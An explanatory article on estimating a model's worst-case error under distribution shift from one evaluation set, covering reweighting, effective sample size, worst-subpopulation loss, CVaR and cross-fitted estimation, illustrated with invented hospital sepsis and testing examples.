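# Finding the distribution shifts that would most degrade a model, using one evaluation set

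## What one evaluation set can say about other populations

A predictive model uses the recorded facts of a case to guess an outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease or a borrower will repay a loan. Before the model is used, its developers usually test it on an evaluation set, a fixed sample of cases that have known answers and were kept out of training. They give each case a loss, a number that grows as the guess gets worse (in the simplest version, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), and report the average. A hospital or bank then uses the model on other people, who may be older or sicker than those in the sample, or have doctors with different habits. A distribution shift is a difference of this kind between the population behind the evaluation set and the population where the model is used.

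Over roughly the past five years, several research groups have developed ways to search a single evaluation set for the distribution shifts that would most degrade a trained model. These methods reweight the evaluation set, counting some cases more and others less, so that it represents a different population.

### Why one average does not settle the matter

Sepsis alerts in American hospitals give an idea of how much a model's performance can vary between populations. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, offers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version, based on three sites. (The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5.) *A Systematic Review and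 Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies with a total of 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The highest and lowest came from the same study, so differences in study method are unlikely to explain the spread.

A model can also perform better elsewhere. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They measured AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 at Epic's three sites. The confidence intervals extend only about 0.01 to either side, so chance doesn't explain the differences. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients, which makes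 the comparison somewhat less direct. Still, when the alarm was set at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, it went off for 17% of the encounters without sepsis at one site and 4% at another.

A model can have higher error in a new population just because hard cases are more common there. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) includes a simulation in which large values of one input make the outcome harder to predict, and the target population has more of those large values. The same model has a mean squared error of 0.47 in the source population and 0.74 in the target.

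The natural remedy is to test models in more places, but few developers appear to have done so. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reviews models for intensive care. Only a third of its studies tested their model on an outside dataset, and the AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 when they did. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 903 devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's list up to August 2024. It found clinical performance studies for 505 devices, while the documents for another 218 explicitly said there was no such study. Of the 505 studies, 145 gave separate information for each sex and 117 for age groups. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that study sites were reported for 127 of 691 devices, with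 a median of four sites. Companies may have run tests that they never published.

Collecting data from other populations can be expensive, and sometimes there are worse obstacles. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) gives the example of a loan model, where it would be unethical to force bank customers to change their spending habits to measure the effect on the model's error. The paper also points out that extra datasets teach little if nobody can say how they differ. If accuracy drops at a fifth hospital, for example, that result alone doesn't show how the model will perform at a sixth.

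### Reweighting by hand

Take 1,000 invented patients. A model guesses from their records whether each has a certain disease. Clinicians ordered a laboratory test for some of them, and the order is itself a clue, because doctors tend to test the people they already suspect. (The set-up follows the running example of Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, who took their inspiration from Subbaswamy and colleagues. The numbers are made up.)

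| Group | Patients | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 140 | 10% | 14 |
| Sick, untested | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| Healthy, tested | 160 | 25% | 40 |
| Healthy, untested | 640 | 5% | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | 12.2% | 122 |

The model does badly where the clue misleads it, on sick people whom nobody tested and on healthy people whom somebody did.

Suppose a second hospital, Eastfield, is thinking of buying the model. As at the first hospital, one patient in five is sick and clinicians test 70% of the sick. But Eastfield's clinicians test half of the healthy patients, while the first hospital's test a fifth. A sample of 1,000 Eastfield patients would therefore have 400 healthy tested patients and 400 healthy untested ones. The table has 160 healthy tested patients, so each counts 2.5 times, and 640 healthy untested patients, so each counts 0.625 times. Each sick patient still counts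 once. The 40 errors among the healthy tested patients become 100, the 32 among the healthy untested patients become 20, and the 50 among the sick stay at 50. That makes 170 errors in 1,000, or 17.0%.

The numbers 2.5, 0.625 and 1 are weights. A weight says how much more common a kind of case is in the shifted population than in the original one. Write P(v) for the share of cases of kind v in the original population and Q(v) for their share in the shifted one, and the general rule takes two lines:

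average loss under Q = Σ Q(v) · loss(v)

= Σ P(v) · [Q(v) / P(v)] · loss(v) = average under P of (weight × loss)

The first line is the definition of an average, and the second multiplies and divides by P(v). With a finite sample, one multiplies each observed loss by its weight and takes the mean. Thams and colleagues remark that the method needs only the losses, not the model, so an outside reviewer could do the whole calculation from a spreadsheet. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) traces the use of such weights in validating models to a 2007 paper by Sugiyama and colleagues, and survey statisticians were already using similar estimators in the 1950s.

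The 17.0% figure depends on the assumption that only the sizes of the four groups differ between the hospitals, while the mix of patients within each group stays the same. For example, the model must be wrong about healthy tested patients as often at Eastfield as at the first hospital. This assumption can fail if Eastfield's clinicians choose whom to test for reasons that nobody recorded at the first hospital.

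The weights for a real population usually have to be estimated. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) reweighted a test set of 20,770 chest X-rays to estimate how well a model would do in a population where patients' earlier hospital notes gave no hint of the diagnosis. They weighted each patient by the overall frequency of the patient's true label divided by the probability of that label given the notes. For example, if 10% of patients have a condition, a patient who has it but had only a 2% chance of having it given their notes counts five times. After reweighting, the AUROC fell for all 13 diagnoses, and for six of them by more than chance would explain. The probabilities came from a text classifier that the researchers had trained, and those six diagnoses tended to be the ones where its probabilities best matched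 the observed frequencies. It is therefore hard to tell whether the model is less affected by the shift on the other seven diagnoses or whether their weights were less accurate.

### The cost of uneven weights

Reweighting creates no new patients. At Eastfield the answer leans heavily on 160 people, and the more unequal the weights, the fewer people the answer really depends on. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

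effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives an equivalent formula for the effective sample size, which divides the sample size by one plus the variance of the weights when the weights average 1. For Eastfield, the weights of the 1,000 patients sum to 1,000 and the squared weights sum to 1,450, so the effective sample size is about 690.

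That is a rule of thumb, and it assumes that the weights are unrelated to outcomes. *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for survey weighting, notes this assumption in the equivalent formula by the statistician Leslie Kish. The assumption fails in this example, because the healthy tested patients carry the largest weight and also have more errors than average. Taking the weights as given, the standard error of the 17.0% is about 1.6 percentage points, whereas 690 ordinary cases would give 1.4, so the sample is really worth closer to 570 cases. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, find so many approximations in the formula's derivation that they doubt it counts as a reasonable estimate at all. The formula is still useful as a quick way to notice trouble.

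Suppose that, to examine the group on which a model performs worst, an analyst keeps a share a of the n cases, counts them equally and drops the rest. Each kept case then has weight 1/a and the others have weight 0. The weights sum to n and their squares sum to n/a, so the effective sample size is n² divided by n/a, which is a times n. With 1,000 patients, that is 200 when a = 0.2 and 50 when a = 0.05. An error rate of 30% among 50 patients has a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 43%. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that small shares may require a large dataset.

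A single estimate can also produce an extreme weight. If the condition affects 10% of patients, a sufferer whose chance of having it was estimated from their notes at one in a thousand would count a hundred times. Wang and colleagues limited this by cutting their probabilities off at 0.001 and 0.999.

### Support

Reweighting works only if every kind of case in the new population also occurs in the old one. In other words, the old population's support, the set of kinds of case that occur in it, must include the new population's support. Otherwise, some weights have a zero in the denominator, and a larger sample doesn't help.

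Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example that some things happen in an intensive care unit that cannot happen in an emergency department, so emergency department data do not permit a reliable estimate for intensive care. Suppose all 1,000 patients in the table came from an emergency department, and the new population is a hospital where 30% of patients are in intensive care. The table has no intensive-care patients to count more often. Software will still produce a figure by averaging over the cases it has, but that figure will describe only the other 70% of patients. If the error among those is still 12.2%, we can conclude from these data only that the error in the whole hospital is between 8.5% (if the model is right about every intensive-care patient) and 38.5% (if it is wrong about all of them).

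Thin support, where the evaluation set has only a few examples of a group, is a milder form of the same problem. The table has 60 sick untested patients, enough to learn something about them. But for a population made up mostly of such patients, the error estimate would depend mainly on those 60 people, however large the full sample is.

### Which losses to average

The two-line rule covers any quantity that is an average of values computed separately for each case, such as error or log loss. For a single case, log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer, so it is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%.

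Recall, the share of sick patients whom the model catches, is an average over the sick alone. To estimate it for another population, one reweights both the number caught and the number of sick, then divides the first by the second. In the table, recall is 150 out of 200, or 75%, and it is still 75% at Eastfield because nothing changed for the sick. Error rises there only because false alarms go from 9% of healthy patients to 15%.

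The choice of loss determines which shifts look dangerous. A third hypothetical hospital, Westbrook, tests healthy patients at the original rate but only half of the sick. The model would make 70 errors among the sick and 72 among the healthy there, for an error of 14.2%, so it does worse at Eastfield on plain error. But if a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed disease as 5, the average loss per patient is 0.37 at Eastfield and 0.42 at Westbrook, so it does worse at Westbrook. An analyst who searches for the worst shift using plain error will be steered towards hospitals like Eastfield, so it is better to choose the loss before searching.

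The AUROC is defined over pairs of patients, one sick and one healthy, rather than single patients, so reweighting it means weighting each pair by the product of its two patients' weights. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) does this for a model that predicts diabetes from age and body mass index in 5,752 people. The AUROC is 0.743 unweighted and 0.775 after the pairs are weighted to represent the target population. This is not difficult when the weights are known. Searching for the worst cases one at a time is harder, because how badly the model ranks one patient depends on which others are in the group. The AUROC also misses some shifts entirely. If the share of sick patients doubles and nothing else changes, the AUROC stays the same, while the error in the table rises from 12.2% to 15.4%.

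### Training and known targets

Much of the literature on reweighting is about training better models, and some of its difficulties don't apply to evaluation. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes an earlier method that trains a model against its worst subpopulation and has to solve a problem with n² variables at every step, which means a million variables for 1,000 training cases. Evaluation starts with a finished model, so it has no such training steps. Researchers also disagree about whether reweighting helps in training. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), which reweights labelled data first to estimate a model's error on a known target and then to improve the model, recounts an old result that reweighting helps parametric models only when they have the wrong form, along with later negative findings for very flexible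 models. That dispute doesn't affect evaluation, because the two-line rule holds for any model. Evaluation does need data independent of the training set, as Li and colleagues assume, because a model that has memorised its training cases will have small losses on them under any weights.

Predicting accuracy on a known target population is closer to the present task and easier to confuse with it. In that problem, the analyst has records from the new population but no true answers yet. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the common approach, which is to weight the old labelled cases so that the distribution of their features matches that of the new records. This assumes that the probability of each answer given the features has not changed.

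That assumption is false in the hospital example. At the first hospital, 140 of the 300 tested patients (47%) are sick. At Eastfield, where testing is less selective, 140 of 540 (26%) are sick. An analyst who saw only that the share of tested patients had risen from 30% to 54%, and reweighted on that, would predict an error of 14.2%, but the true error is 17.0%. In a search for the worst shift, there are no records from the new population at all, so the analyst first decides which features of the population might change and whether the disease label is among them.

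## Choosing what may change and finding the worst group

Subbaswamy and colleagues' procedure starts with that decision: the analyst sorts the recorded variables, including the true answer, into three sets. The shifting variables, S, may change in distribution. The fixed variables, F, keep their original distribution. The remaining variables, V, keep their original relation to S and F.

This sorting corresponds to a way of writing the original distribution as a product:

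P(F, S, V) = P(F) · P(S | F) · P(V | S, F)

The bar means "given", so P(S | F) is the distribution of the shifting variables among cases with the same values of the fixed variables. The procedure replaces P(S | F) with a new distribution Q(S | F) and keeps the other two factors the same. To study testing habits with the patient table, for example, an analyst would put disease in F and the test order in S. The share of patients who are sick stays at one in five, while the shares of sick and healthy patients who get the test can change. As in the Eastfield calculation, the mix of patients within each of the four groups stays the same.

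Because P(V | S, F) doesn't change, neither does the conditional loss m(S,F), the model's average loss among cases with the same values of S and F. In the patient table, the values of m(S,F) are the error rates of the four groups. The search only has to find the mix of cases that maximizes their average.

The two papers use Z and α differently. Subbaswamy and colleagues write W for the shifting variables and Z for the fixed ones, while Li and colleagues, who fix nothing, write Z for the shifting variables. In the main text of Subbaswamy and colleagues' paper, α is the share of cases left out of the worst group, while Li and colleagues use it for the share kept in the group.

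Different choices of S and F answer different questions. An analyst who puts patients' demographics and history in S and leaves F empty is asking what would happen if the hospital served different patients. If S also contains all of the model's other inputs, this is called covariate shift. An analyst who puts a test order in S and the information doctors use to decide on the test in F is asking what would happen if the same patients saw doctors with different testing habits. Subbaswamy and colleagues tried both kinds of shift on a real diagnostic model. The worst group's age distribution was very different from the original patients' when all the features could shift, but barely changed when only test ordering could. A hospital that wants to know about testing habits would learn little from a worst group that differs mainly in age.

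### When a shift amounts to a change of policy

A shift in P(test | disease) can be used to predict the effects of a change in a hospital's testing rules only if F contains the confounders, the variables that influence both the test order and the things the order affects.

Reweighting gave an error of 14.2% for Westbrook, the hospital that tests only half of its sick patients. Suppose that the first hospital's clinicians skipped the test for sick patients with mild symptoms, and that the model also misses mild cases most often. The 60% error rate among untested sick patients then comes from mild cases. If the first hospital adopted Westbrook's testing rate, it would leave another 40 sick patients untested, and these would have more obvious symptoms. The model might miss only 30% of them, which would put the error at 13.0%. An error of 14.2% could still occur at a hospital with more patients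 like the 60 in the table, but it wouldn't result from the new policy. To estimate the policy's effect, the analyst would need to include symptom severity in F.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove two versions of the condition, both for a single shifting variable S. They assume a causal diagram in which each variable depends on its direct causes and some random noise. If there are no hidden common causes, F need only contain all the variables that S does not affect. Replacing P(S | F) is then the same as replacing the rule that generates S. If there are hidden common causes, F must contain every variable linked to S by a chain of hidden common causes, along with the direct causes of S and of those linked variables.

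Including extra variables in F doesn't invalidate the causal interpretation as long as they come before S in the causal order. Length of stay would be a bad choice in the testing example because a real change in testing could change how long patients stay, and the search would wrongly hold that constant. The analyst has to supply the causal diagram, and people can reasonably disagree about it.

### The worst half of the patients

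Next, the analyst chooses the retained share a, the fraction of the population that the worst group must contain (a later section discusses how to choose it). A selection rule h(S,F) gives the fraction of each kind of case that goes into the group, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The worst-case loss is the highest average loss that any permitted rule can produce:

worst-case loss = maximum over h of (1/a) · E[h(S,F) · m(S,F)]

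subject to 0 ≤ h(S,F) ≤ 1 and E[h(S,F) | F] = a

Here E means the average over the original population. The last condition requires the rule to retain the same share a at every value of F, which keeps the distribution of F fixed. For example, if the rule retains half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones, one patient in five is still sick.

With a = 0.5, one can find the worst group in the patient table by hand. The table below lists the groups from highest to lowest error rate.

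| Group | Error rate | Patients | Kept when disease and testing shift | Kept when only testing shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, untested | 60% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Healthy, tested | 25% | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Sick, tested | 10% | 140 | 140 | 40 |
| Healthy, untested | 5% | 640 | 140 | 240 |
| Total | 12.2% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Errors in the worst group | | | 97 (19.4%) | 92 (18.4%) |

When disease and testing can both shift, F is empty and the analyst works down the list until there are 500 patients. The first three groups supply 360, and 140 healthy untested patients make up the rest. The expected number of errors is 36 + 40 + 14 + 7 = 97, an error rate of 19.4%.

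When only testing can shift, the analyst must choose 100 of the 200 sick patients and 400 of the 800 healthy ones. From the sick, the analyst takes all 60 untested patients first, then 40 tested ones, for 40 errors. From the healthy, the analyst takes all 160 tested patients first, then 240 untested ones, for 52 errors. The total is 92 errors among 500 patients, or 18.4%.

The two error rates are close, but the groups call for different warnings. In the 19.4% group, 40% of patients are sick, twice the original share, and clinicians still test 70% of the sick, as they did originally. In the 18.4% group, clinicians test 40% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, so a test order doesn't help predict who is sick. A hospital that read only the first result might monitor just its disease rate, but it should also check how selectively its doctors order the test.

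Subbaswamy and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with simulated data. The true boundary between the two classes is wavy, the model's boundary is a straight line, and the worst group contains a tenth of the cases. If both inputs can shift, the group consists of the misclassified points furthest from the line. If the first input is fixed, the group must include a tenth of the points at every value of that input, including values where the line fits fairly well.

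### Why the solution is a cutoff

In both columns of the table, the worst group takes the kinds of case with the highest conditional loss first. This is true in general, because if a group included cases with a conditional loss of 10% but left out others with the same F and a conditional loss of 25%, swapping them would raise the average without changing the distribution of F. The worst group therefore contains everything with a conditional loss above a cutoff, q(F), and nothing below it. The cutoff can differ between values of F.

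A short argument turns this into a formula. Take cases with one value of F and pick any number q. Since every permitted rule retains a share a of these cases,

(1/a) · E[h · m | F] = q + (1/a) · E[h · (m − q) | F] ≤ q + (1/a) · E[(m − q)₊ | F]

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The equality holds because subtracting q inside the average takes away exactly the q added in front. The inequality holds because h lies between 0 and 1, so no rule can do better than to keep every case with m above q and drop every case with m below it. Every choice of q thus gives an upper bound on the loss of every permitted group. The two sides are equal when q is the cutoff that leaves a share a of the cases above it. Averaging over F gives

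worst-case loss = E[q(F) + (1/a) · (m(S,F) − q(F))₊], with q(F) chosen to make this as small as possible.

This is the dual form of the problem, and it replaces a search over all selection rules with a search for one number at each value of F. Subbaswamy and colleagues derive it with Lagrange multipliers and point out that finding q(F) is quantile regression, a standard problem.

The formula matches the table. When only testing shifts, the cutoff is 10% for the sick and 5% for the healthy. Among the sick, the 30% who are untested have a loss 50 points above the cutoff, so the bound is 10% + 2 × 0.3 × 50% = 40%. Among the healthy, 20% have a loss 20 points above the cutoff, so the bound is 5% + 2 × 0.2 × 20% = 13%. One patient in five is sick, so the average is 18.4%. When disease and testing both shift, one cutoff applies to everybody. The bound is lowest, at 19.4%, when the cutoff is 5%.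 It is 20.8% when the cutoff is 10% and 24.4% when the cutoff is 0. If the conditional losses are right, a badly chosen cutoff can only make the bound too high. Estimating those losses from a finite sample is harder, and the next section covers it.

### Conditional value-at-risk

With F empty, the worst-case loss is the average of the highest conditional losses over a total share a of the population. In finance, this kind of tail average is called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. A portfolio's value-at-risk at the 95% level is the amount that its loss will stay below with 95% probability, and its CVaR is the average loss in the remaining 5% of outcomes. In the notation used here, value-at-risk is the cutoff and a is 0.05. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) showed that one can compute CVaR by minimising the same expression as in the dual form, without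 finding the value-at-risk first.

The cutoff alone would be a poor summary of a model's weaknesses. If the model in the table were wrong about every untested sick patient, instead of 60% of them, the cutoff would still be 5%, but the tail average would rise from 19.4% to 24.2%.

Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that losses vary smoothly, so that no block of outcomes has a loss exactly at the cutoff. The patient table breaks this assumption because 640 healthy untested patients share a conditional loss of 5%. In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) explains how to split such a block and include only enough of it to fill the tail, so the worst group includes 140 of these patients. It doesn't matter which 140 are chosen, because the calculation uses only their average loss.

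The worst-case loss here averages the worst conditional losses, whereas a portfolio's CVaR in finance averages the worst individual losses. If we applied the financial version to the patients, we would rank the records by their own loss. The worst 500 would then include all 122 errors and 378 patients whom the model got right, for an error rate of 24.4%.

No mix of the four groups reaches that figure at a = 0.5. The error could be that high only if the model did worse within at least one group than it did in the evaluation set. The figure also adds no information, since it is the average error of 12.2% divided by 0.5. A model with the same average error spread evenly over all patients would get 24.4% too, even though no change in disease or testing rates would affect its error.

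Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, object that training methods that rank records by individual loss can end up giving more weight to every misclassified case, even though a high observed loss may be due to random noise. In a toy regression problem, they show that ordinary average loss greatly understates the worst-case loss over subpopulations and that the record-level version overstates it. The record-level figure is still useful as an upper bound. No group of half the patients can have an error rate above 24.4%, even a group defined by something nobody recorded. But the figure is far too pessimistic as a description of what a change in testing habits could do.

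### What happens as more variables shift

An analyst can run the same search with other choices of S and F. At a = 0.5, the patient table gives these results:

| Shifting variables | Fixed variables | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | None | 14.7% |
| Disease | None | 15.4% |
| Testing | Disease | 18.4% |
| Disease and testing | None | 19.4% |
| The whole record, including the model's error | None | 24.4% |

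Adding a shifting variable while F stays the same can only raise the worst-case loss or leave it unchanged. Every selection rule that was available before is still available, because a rule is free to ignore the new variable, and it still produces the same average loss. The search keeps all its old options and gains some new ones. Moving a variable from F to S has the same effect for a slightly different reason. The rules can use the same information as before, but they have one less condition to satisfy. That is why the figure rises from 18.4% to 19.4% when disease moves from F to S. (These statements are about the true worst-case losses. Estimates from a small sample can come out in the wrong order.)

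Li and colleagues give a real example of what a second variable can add. They found that the error of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, varied considerably between groups defined by age and race together, in ways that a breakdown by age or race alone did not reveal.

Fixing a variable that was previously in the remaining set, however, can move the result in either direction. In the first row of the table, disease belongs to V, so the share of sick people among tested patients has to stay at 47%. Adding tested patients therefore adds sick people, and the disease rate in the worst group rises from 20% to 31%. This is a strange way to model a change in testing habits, since ordering more tests doesn't make people ill. In the third row, disease is in F, so the disease rate stays at 20% and the search can look for groups in which the wrong people are tested. This raises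 the worst-case error from 14.7% to 18.4%.

For another model, adding disease to F would lower the worst-case error. Suppose a model is wrong about 25% of the sick and 9% of the healthy, whether or not they were tested. With testing in S and nothing in F, its worst-case error is 14.0%, only because the search selects extra sick patients along with the tested ones. Adding disease to F brings it down to the model's average error, 12.2%. Leaving a variable out of both sets therefore doesn't remove its influence, so an analyst should ask whether its relation to S would stay the same elsewhere.

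Letting more variables shift gives a more cautious figure, but not necessarily a more useful one. Duchi and colleagues note that letting everything shift may be too conservative when only some variables, such as geographic location, are likely to change. It is sensible to fix the variables one can check. For example, Eastfield knows its own disease rate, and if that rate matches the first hospital's, there is little reason to let the search double it. If nobody knows where the model will be used next, it makes more sense to let the disease rate shift too. In this table, that adds only one percentage point, so most of the danger comes from testing habits.

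### The retained share as a limit on weights

Choosing a worst group of share a is equivalent to searching over all reweightings in which no weight exceeds 1/a. This is because a selection rule that keeps a fraction h of some kind of case gives it a weight of h/a, and h is at most 1. With a = 0.5, no kind of case can become more than twice as common. If variables F are held fixed, the limit applies separately at each value of F, so Q(S | F) / P(S | F) can be at most 1/a.

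In the hospital example, the first hospital leaves 30% of its sick patients untested and tests 20% of its healthy patients. Under this limit, each share can at most double, to 60% and 40%. The search at a = 0.5 therefore covers every hospital that has the same disease rate and tests between 40% and 100% of the sick and between 0% and 40% of the healthy. The worst of these hospitals tests 40% of each group.

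Westbrook falls inside this range, but Eastfield does not, because its healthy tested patients need a weight of 2.5. Eastfield's error of 17.0% is lower than 18.4%, but the search at a = 0.5 did not guarantee this. To cover Eastfield, the analyst would have to lower a to 0.4, which raises the worst-case error to 21.5%.

Rockafellar also describes CVaR as the worst average over all reweightings with a capped weight. His formula gives the cap as 1/α, where α is the probability level, such as 0.95. But his own definition of the tail requires a cap of 1/(1 − α), which is 1/a in the notation used here.

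The cap also connects the method to distributionally robust optimisation, a family of techniques that train a model to do well on the worst distribution in a permitted set. This set is usually a "ball" around the original distribution, with a radius that limits the divergence from it. A divergence measures how much two distributions differ. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) shows that, for simple mixtures of populations, the best model changes as the ball grows, from one that minimises the average loss to one that minimises the loss of the worst subpopulation.

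Subbaswamy and colleagues show that their worst-case loss fits this framework. The divergence is the logarithm of the largest weight, and the radius is log(1/a), or about 0.69 for a = 0.5.

Other divergences lead to different worst cases. Bounding the Rényi divergence of order 2, one of a family that Duchi and colleagues consider, limits the average squared weight and so sets a minimum effective sample size. The worst group with 19.4% errors has an effective sample size of 640. If the analyst drops the cap on individual weights and requires only an effective sample size of at least 640, the worst-case error rises to 22.7%. Each untested sick patient then counts about 3.6 times, where the cap allowed only 2.

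People can understand the retained share without knowing what a divergence is. A reviewer can tell a hospital that the model's error is at most 18.4% in any half of the patients chosen by testing and disease, provided the half has the usual disease rate. Few people could say whether a Rényi divergence of 0.45 is large or small for a hospital.

None of these balls solves the problem of support. Some researchers use other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data points must move to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein ball can include kinds of case that never occurred in the evaluation set, but Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that such sets are harder to compute with and often require restrictions on the loss. The analyst would also need to know the model's loss on cases that nobody has observed.

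## Estimating the worst-case loss from a finite sample

The calculation of the 19.4% and 18.4% error rates for the worst half of the patients assumes that the four conditional losses are known, but in practice nobody observes them. A record shows whether the model was right or wrong about one patient, while m(S,F) is the average loss over everyone with the same S and F, including people outside the sample. Li and colleagues call this a key technical challenge in estimating the worst-case loss.

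With four large groups, the analyst can estimate m well by averaging the losses within each one. But if S includes age, blood pressure and a dozen laboratory results, no two patients have the same values, so each group has one member. The analyst then has to fit a second model that predicts the first model's loss from S and F. Here m̂ denotes this fitted version of m, and q̂ denotes the cutoff computed from it.

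### Memorising and over-smoothing

Suppose the analyst adds each patient's exact admission time to S, and that admission times are unrelated to the evaluated model's errors. The true worst-case loss for a = 0.5 is still 19.4%. But a flexible loss model can use the admission times to tell all 1,000 patients apart and memorise their losses, so that m̂ is 1 for the 122 patients with errors and 0 for the rest. The analyst then reports the record-level figure of 24.4%, wrongly treating chance variation in the losses as a weakness of the evaluated model.

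Less extreme fits have the same problem. If the analyst sorts each of the four groups by admission time and averages the losses of ten patients at a time, some of the averages will be high by chance, and the search will pick those. The expected estimate of the worst-case loss is about 23%.

A fit can also be too smooth. Suppose the analyst uses a linear regression with one term for disease and one for testing. Such a regression can't express the fact that an absent test misleads the model about sick patients but not about healthy ones. Least squares gives these values:

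| Group | Patients | True error rate | Fitted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, untested | 60 | 60% | 23.1% |
| Healthy, tested | 160 | 25% | 11.2% |
| Sick, tested | 140 | 10% | 25.8% |
| Healthy, untested | 640 | 5% | 8.5% |

The 60 patients on whom the model does worst no longer stand out, and m̂ averages only 15.9% over the half of patients where it is highest. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that regularisation, which penalises a flexible model to keep it from fitting noise, can smooth over rare kinds of case with high loss in this way. The risk is greatest when a is small.

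### The cross-fitted estimator

Both groups of researchers deal with these problems by fitting m on one part of the data and checking it against real losses on another. The procedure of Subbaswamy and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Divide the cases at random into folds (they used ten) and set one fold aside.
2. On the other folds, fit m̂ by regressing the loss on S and F.
3. On the same folds, fit q̂(F), the value that m̂ exceeds for a share a of the cases at each value of F. If F is empty, this is a single number.
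4. In the fold that was set aside, select the cases with m̂ above q̂. Write ĥ = 1 for these and ĥ = 0 for the rest.
5. Give each case in that fold a score, where ℓ is its actual loss:

score = q̂ + (1/a) · (m̂ − q̂)₊ + (1/a) · ĥ · (ℓ − m̂)

6. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average all the scores.

This rotation is called cross-fitting. The first two terms of the score are the dual form with the fitted values plugged in. The last term is a correction that adds the difference between actual and predicted loss among the selected cases.

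In the linear regression example, the fitted values predict 79.7 errors among the 500 selected patients, a rate of 15.9%. If the held-out patients have the error rates in the table, 97 errors occur. The difference of 17.3 errors is 3.5% of 500, and adding 3.5 points to 15.9% gives the correct rate, 19.4%. The regression's fitted values were badly wrong, but it happened to select the right patients.

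Without cross-fitting, the correction would be computed on the same cases the model was fitted on. If the model had memorised their losses, ℓ − m̂ would be 0 for every case, so the correction would leave the estimate at 24.4%.

Li and colleagues derive the same correction from a Taylor expansion. To first order, the error from using m̂ in place of m is the average of m̂ − ℓ over the selected group, which one can estimate from held-out data and subtract. The remaining error is second-order, roughly the square of the error in the fit. Statisticians call such an estimator debiased, although some bias remains.

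The fit for m doesn't depend on a, so an analyst can fit m once and refit only the cutoff for each retained share.

### Standard errors and intervals

The variance comes from the spread of the scores:

σ̂² = average of (score − estimate)²

95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 · σ̂ / √n

This example uses the worst half of the patients when disease and testing can both shift, and assumes that the fitted values are all correct. The cutoff is 5%. The score is 1.95 for selected patients the model got wrong, −0.05 for selected patients it got right, and 0.05 for everyone else. The scores average 0.194, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 1,000 gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points and an interval from 15.8% to 23.0%.

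For a 0-or-1 loss, the variance usually grows roughly as 1/a, because the factor of 1/a² that Subbaswamy and colleagues point out applies to only a share a of the cases. With a = 0.05, the worst group consists of 50 sick untested patients, and the standard error rises to 6.9 points.

*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) studies the closely related problem of estimating how a new policy would affect the worst-affected share of people when nobody can observe its effect on any one person. Kallus notes that to compare the worst-affected group with the average, an analyst should compute an interval for the difference directly, by subtracting the two scores case by case. In the patient table, the worst half has an error rate 7.2 points above the average, and the interval for that difference is 7.2 ± 2.0. The interval for the worst-case loss is almost twice as wide, at ± 3.6, because it also includes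 uncertainty about the model's overall error rate, which affects both the worst-case loss and the average.

When losses are estimated for different retained shares, the estimate for a smaller worst group can also be lower than the estimate for a larger one, which is impossible for the true losses. Kallus recommends sorting the estimates to remove these reversals. Sorting can only improve the estimates and does not affect the intervals.

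### How accurate the fits must be

These intervals are valid in large samples if m̂ and q̂ approach the truth fast enough. Subbaswamy and colleagues require the largest error in m̂, over all values of S and F, to shrink faster than n^(−1/3), and the cutoff q̂ to approach the true quantile of m̂ at the same rate. Li and colleagues use the same rates for their estimator, and Kallus requires only a rate of n^(−1/4) for the counterpart of m.

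The error of an ordinary average shrinks like n^(−1/2), but the auxiliary models' errors can shrink more slowly, like n^(−1/3). If the sample grows from 1,000 cases to 64,000, n^(−1/2) falls by a factor of eight and n^(−1/3) by a factor of four. The slower rate allows flexible methods such as neural networks. If the auxiliary models learn too slowly, the intervals may be wrong. If they never approach the truth because the analyst chose a form that can't represent it, the estimate itself may converge to the wrong value.

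The condition is still demanding because it applies to the largest error rather than the typical one. A fit that is excellent for 99% of patients but badly wrong for the rest violates it. The analyst also has no direct way to check a rate using one sample of one size.

#### Ties between cases

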